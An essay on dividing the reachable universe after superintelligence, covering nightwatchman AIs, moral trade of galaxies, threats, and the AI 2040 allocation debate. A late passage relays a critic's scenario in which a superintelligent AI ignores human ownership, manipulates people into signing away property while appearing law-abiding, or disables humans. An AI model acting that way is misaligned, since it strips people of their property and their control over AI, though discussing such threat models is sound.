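A flaw shared by every nightwatchman could be disastrous, since they would dominate every settlement. Using several designs makes a shared flaw less likely, but makes it more likely that some settlements have a flaw. If each design has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, using only one means a 1% chance that the flaw is everywhere. With ten independent designs, a flaw in all of them is almost impossible, but the chance that at least one is flawed is nearly 10%. Ten designs are probably better for preventing suffering, because a failure would affect only some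 settlements, but one design is better for preventing vacuum decay, because a single rogue settlement could destroy everything in its path.

The nightwatchmen would also have to monitor a great deal, probably including every large factory, and some people would think life under permanent surveillance was worse even if it worked well. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another, but nobody would then be there to stop suffering. Forethought supports the plan only if there are strong guarantees that the AI would enforce nothing beyond the agreed rules, and would probably oppose it otherwise.

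The ban on suffering would be especially hard to write. The idea of a nightwatchman comes from the space supplement to *AI 2040 Plan A*. One commenter there notes that the supplement admits that torture and slavery are difficult to define and that a superintelligent AI might have to help. A definition would also need a threshold. If each of 10²² star systems contained one person in torment, no nightwatchman would see astronomical suffering in its own system, yet the total number of people in torment would be a trillion times the Earth's present population. The rule would therefore have to limit how much suffering each settlement could contain, and somebody would have to choose that limit before the first probe left.

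## Dividing the reachable universe among different values

Even a perfectly enforced ban on suffering would not determine what settlers should do with their galaxies. People with different values could take different parts of the universe, though those who argue about its best use tend to assume that all of it must be used the same way.

*Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, a post on the EA Forum, proposes sending self-copying probes at nearly the speed of light to turn as much unthinking matter as possible into hedonium. The probes would spare any solar system with life, so that art and culture could continue there in case pleasure isn't all that matters. One commenter wants a lot of matter to become art, culture and diverse conscious beings, and refuses to give 99.9999% of the universe to hedonium. But the commenter is happy for the proposer to make hedonium in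 the proposer's own part of the universe, or to trade for more bliss in other places where little else would be lost.

The remaining 0.0001% would be about 20,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, so the commenter must want more than somewhere to live. They seem to want art and diversity on a scale that grows with the available resources, which makes a deal harder than it would be with someone content with one galaxy.

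### Why people might never agree

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that everyone is unlikely to agree on values even after enough thought. If they did, there would be no need to divide the universe. The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles they may end up far apart. On this analogy, people agree as much as they do today partly because they have done so little moral reflection.

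If there is an objectively correct morality, it may seem so strange that people don't want to follow it. For example, you might buy your partner a birthday present now even if you suspect that, after thinking for a million years, you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger. If there is no objective morality, nothing makes different people reach the same values when they reflect.

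The second half of this argument is more convincing than the first, because people's dislike of strange conclusions could fade over centuries. Still, the argument counts against the view that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and then doing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how popular this view was among readers of their drafts.

### Deals that give both sides nearly everything

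Moral trade is a voluntary exchange that people make because they think it improves the world. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, he can start recycling and she can stop dropping litter in return, and both will think the world is better.

The same idea could work for galaxies. Suppose 99% of people care only about how much of the Milky Way they have, while the other 1% hold a linear view on which every galaxy counts equally. The majority starts with 99% of every galaxy and the minority with 1%. They then agree that the majority gets the whole Milky Way and the minority gets everything else.

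| Group | Value achieved before the trade | Value achieved after the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, who want the Milky Way | 99% | 100% |
| Minority, who want as many galaxies as possible | 1% | 99.999999995% |

The minority gives up 1% of the majority's home galaxy and gets 99% of all the other galaxies. The majority also gains, because it now owns all of its home galaxy.

Real people would probably have some use for distant galaxies, so the minority would have to offer more for them. It could give up resources that are available soon, since people with a linear view may not mind waiting. The groups might also differ in how much they want rocky planets, or in how willing they are to accept a galaxy that aliens may already have taken.

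Forethought notes that the timing of the deal matters. Many people today would give up a distant galaxy for a comfortable life. Once everyone is rich, they will already have that, and may want only things they can never get enough of. Those things needn't be noble, since a person could want a thousand more copies of themselves, galaxies to keep as collector's items, or a bigger art installation than a rival's.

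There is little sign so far that great wealth makes people more generous, though it might, since one person can enjoy only so many luxuries. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence about people who are millions of times richer, but it doesn't suggest that most of the universe would go to good causes.

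### When both sides want every galaxy

Trade helps two groups with linear views much less. If one wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, swapping one ordinary galaxy for another helps neither. They gain only if they can find a use of matter that both like, such as a society of beings who are blissful and wise.

Suppose each such galaxy gives both groups a fraction h of what they could get from a galaxy designed for them alone. Sharing is then worthwhile if h is more than a half. With equal holdings and h at 0.8, both groups go from 50% of the possible value to 80%. A group that starts with only 10% can benefit too. If half of all galaxies become shared ones and the larger group has the rest to itself, it gets

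0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9,

which is what it had before, while the smaller group goes from 10% to 40%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect h to be low, because the most efficient way of producing each kind of value is probably very specific. If the best hedonium cannot think, making it wise could remove nearly all of the pleasure. Similar values can make compromise harder. For example, two people who agree that worship matters most, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

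This limits what altruists could achieve by buying out everyone with modest wishes. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist and everybody starts with an equal share, altruists own 0.1% of the galaxies at first, and about 1% once the people with linear preferences have bought out everyone else at the same price. Selfish or mistaken buyers would own most of the rest, and the altruists might disagree with one another.

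### Objecting to what others do with their share

Some people care about what happens in galaxies they don't own. Suppose you think a galaxy of hedonium is as bad as a galaxy used your way is good. Then splitting the universe equally with a hedonist is worth nothing to you, because the two halves cancel out.

In the comments on *AI 2040*, a scenario about how the world could handle superintelligence, one reader objects to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. A defender points to the scenario's rules against slavery and torture, and suggests adding a right to leave. The defender also says that people used to fight wars over religion, and that agreeing to tolerate each other worked better than most other deals. Settlers would probably not keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years anyway.

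Another commenter answers that believers could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful, and that others would copy them to prove their own devotion. If AI makes such lock-in possible, the way religions have changed on Earth is a poor guide to their future. The first reader's complaint also covers more than cruelty, since a galaxy without slavery or torture could still be dull and narrow when it might have been wonderful.

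A seller who worries mainly about suffering could offer much better terms to a buyer who accepts permanent inspection. But inspection is difficult over such distances. In its nightwatchman proposal, Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, makes hedonium for Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, while Andy runs copies of Earl. A computer running hedonium may look the same from outside as one running copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for two million years, and will keep making hedonium in the meantime. An AI guard in each galaxy could enforce the contract, if both Earl and Andy trusted the guards. Dividing up the galaxies requires less trust, because neither side depends on the other to keep producing anything.

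### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat vast numbers of them unless he gives her some of his galaxies. If he refuses and she means it, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, she uses his galaxies for something he thinks is worthless. Either way, he would probably prefer that Alice had never existed.

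Even rare threats could do enormous damage. If one galaxy of suffering cancels out 99 good ones, using 1% of all galaxies to carry out threats brings the total value to zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat is carried out. They are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented this, or that it would last. They also say they haven't studied threats in depth. Little has been published on the subject, partly because writing about threats may encourage them.

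### How likely a mostly-great future is

A mostly-great future is one with more than half the value of a best feasible future. Whether trade leads to one depends on which moral view is correct. The table gives Forethought's verdicts. The middle column covers the case where people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

| Correct view | With some threats carried out | With threats prevented |
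|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on value, bad subtracted from good first, bad not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but bad weighted heavily | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Upper limit on value, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Linear, bad not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely if other linear views want different things | Unlikely |
| Linear, bad weighted heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely |

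The third row may overstate how well a world without threats would turn out. On the views in that row, a single miserable star system can be enough to spoil the future, and neglect can cause misery as easily as malice can.

MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future was less than 1% of what it could be. Some of these arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and he lowered it to between 5% and 10% after working through them in more depth. The estimate is an average over good and bad outcomes, not the chance of a mostly-great future. It is his personal judgement and can't be calculated from the table.

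MacAskill and Moorhouse use rough numbers to argue that such a low figure gives you little reason to grab power so that more of the universe reflects your own values. If hardly anyone's values would converge, multiplying your power a hundredfold from a billionth of the world's total would add only about a millionth of the value you could get by controlling everything. They think that in a world where values do tend to converge, someone who spent a lifetime reducing the risk of extinction or improving the future could do more than that without taking power from anyone.

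### The dispute over *AI 2040*

All these deals need a starting point. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its epilogue and a supplement on space governance discuss who gets which galaxies. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this discussion out of the main text because galaxy auctions might put off policymakers in Washington.

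In the epilogue, people receive claims on space, each worth on average about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies. Anyone can sell these claims or exchange them for property on Earth, so people who were rich before superintelligence end up owning far more of the universe than others. The plan also sets aside 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically.

A reply posted in July 2026 calls this a permanent underclass, even though its members would be rich by present standards. Its writer would be glad of the *AI 2040* future, and places it in the top few per cent of the outcomes they expect. But they think more galaxies would give their owner more years of life as well as more luxuries. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so their owner could keep a mind running roughly a thousand times as long. Announcing that wealth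 at the time of superintelligence will matter for ever also gives everyone a reason to get rich quickly now and to oppose safety measures that would slow them down.

The reply suggests banning the sale of claims altogether, much as most countries ban the sale of organs. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. One commenter on the scenario worries instead that there wouldn't be enough money on Earth for more than a small minority to sell.

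The price would adjust, though, and a rough calculation suggests that sales could be common. If all 20 billion galaxies together cost as much as the world's present wealth of about $400 trillion, each would cost $20,000. Plenty of people would take $40,000 today for two galaxies they will never see, and someone with $20 billion could buy a million galaxies. If galaxies sold for $200 each instead, the sellers' descendants might well decide that the sale was a swindle and reverse it.

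A complete ban on sales would also block moral trade. In the earlier example, the majority would have to keep distant galaxies it had no use for, and the minority would never get more than 1% of the universe. A milder law could stop people from selling their last thousand stars and let them trade the rest, since there are at least 10²¹ stars within reach, or 100 billion for each of ten billion people. Nobody would be destitute, but some people would still live far longer than others, which is the inequality that the July reply describes as unacceptable.

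Another option is to allocate most of the universe later. One possible schedule in the supplement would give out 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. The July reply's version would allocate only the nearest 1,000 light years now and leave each further shell to a future contest or civic process. That region is a small part of the Milky Way, so people who know more than we do would allocate nearly all of the universe. The main difficulty is stopping early winners from using their gains to win later rounds.

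### Whether anyone would respect the shares

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that superintelligence would preserve people's current wealth ranking. If AI does all the work and everyone has equally good investment advice, everyone's savings would grow at the same rate, so nobody would overtake anyone else.

One critic finds the premise behind this absurd, because property lasts only while somebody with enough power protects it. The Spanish, for example, took the Aztecs' gold. An AI far more powerful than any government would not need to honour ownership records, and could probably persuade people to sign their property away if it wanted to appear law-abiding. If there were many such AIs, they might respect one another's property but ignore ours. Even an AI that cared about humanity would have little reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth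 happened to exist when it arrived.

If people can still choose what to do with the universe, their civilisation has by definition avoided the first of these dangers, but the point about a benevolent AI still applies. A defender of the scenario replies that companies want an AI that acts like an excellent employee, obeying the law and leaving owners in place, rather than one that redistributes everything according to its own idea of the good. If they succeed, shares in an AI company might keep their value simply because nobody had time to replace the old system.

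LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues for deliberately keeping that system. Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis and wanted to replace it, yet wages are now far higher than in his day and political power is more widely spread. This is a useful warning against redesigning everything in advance. But wages rose partly because factories needed workers, and an economy run by superintelligent machines might not need any.

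*AI Rights for Human Safety* suggests letting AIs own property and make contracts too. In its models, humans and AIs each do best by disabling the other, even though a fight would badly harm both. Trade gives each side a reason to leave the other alone. The risk is that AIs would be much better at business than we are, and could end up legally buying most of the galaxies.

### Equal shares, present wealth, or first come, first served

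If the law does hold, the choice of rule makes a large difference to whose values shape the universe.

| Rule | Whose values count | Total wellbeing | People not yet born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Everyone alive at the time, equally | Depends on how many owners care about it and whether they can buy more | No claim, unless the law reserves one |
| Shares by present wealth | Mostly those of the rich | Depends on what a small group happens to want | No claim, except by inheritance |
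| First come, first served | Those of whoever launches soonest and fastest | Lower, if racing wastes resources | No claim, and perhaps nothing left to take |

Equal shares come closest to representing human values as they are, including values that most people dislike. A majority vote on how to use the whole universe could ban hedonium everywhere, but under equal shares hedonists would still get their own part. Dividing the universe by wealth is riskier. Total wellbeing could be higher than under equal shares without trade if the richest thousand people include a few total utilitarians, but far lower if they mostly want monuments.

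A first come, first served rule would also waste energy on racing. Raising a probe's speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy. Ignoring the expansion of space, the faster probe would reach a galaxy a billion light years away about nine million years sooner. That would hardly matter to a civilisation acting together, but in a race the first to arrive gets the galaxy, so every competitor has a reason to use the extra energy. Forethought says it is unclear how much this would waste, because nobody knows how quickly a civilisation could turn a star's energy into faster probes. The winners might be people who care more about acquiring resources than about using them well.

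If each new person received a share of the universe, which seems a fair way to include those not yet born, someone who could copy their own mind ten billion times would own half of it. Counting all copies of a person as one owner would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop a parent from raising a billion slightly different children to want the same things. Giving each new person a share would therefore reward creating as many people as possible, even if nobody valued large numbers of people for their own sake.

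On the total view, how well future people's lives go matters more than whether they own anything, so an owner who fills two galaxies with happy people does a great deal of good even if none of them owns a star. But they would live on someone else's property, under rules they had no part in making. A right to leave wouldn't help them much if the nearest galaxy with a different owner was millions of light years away.
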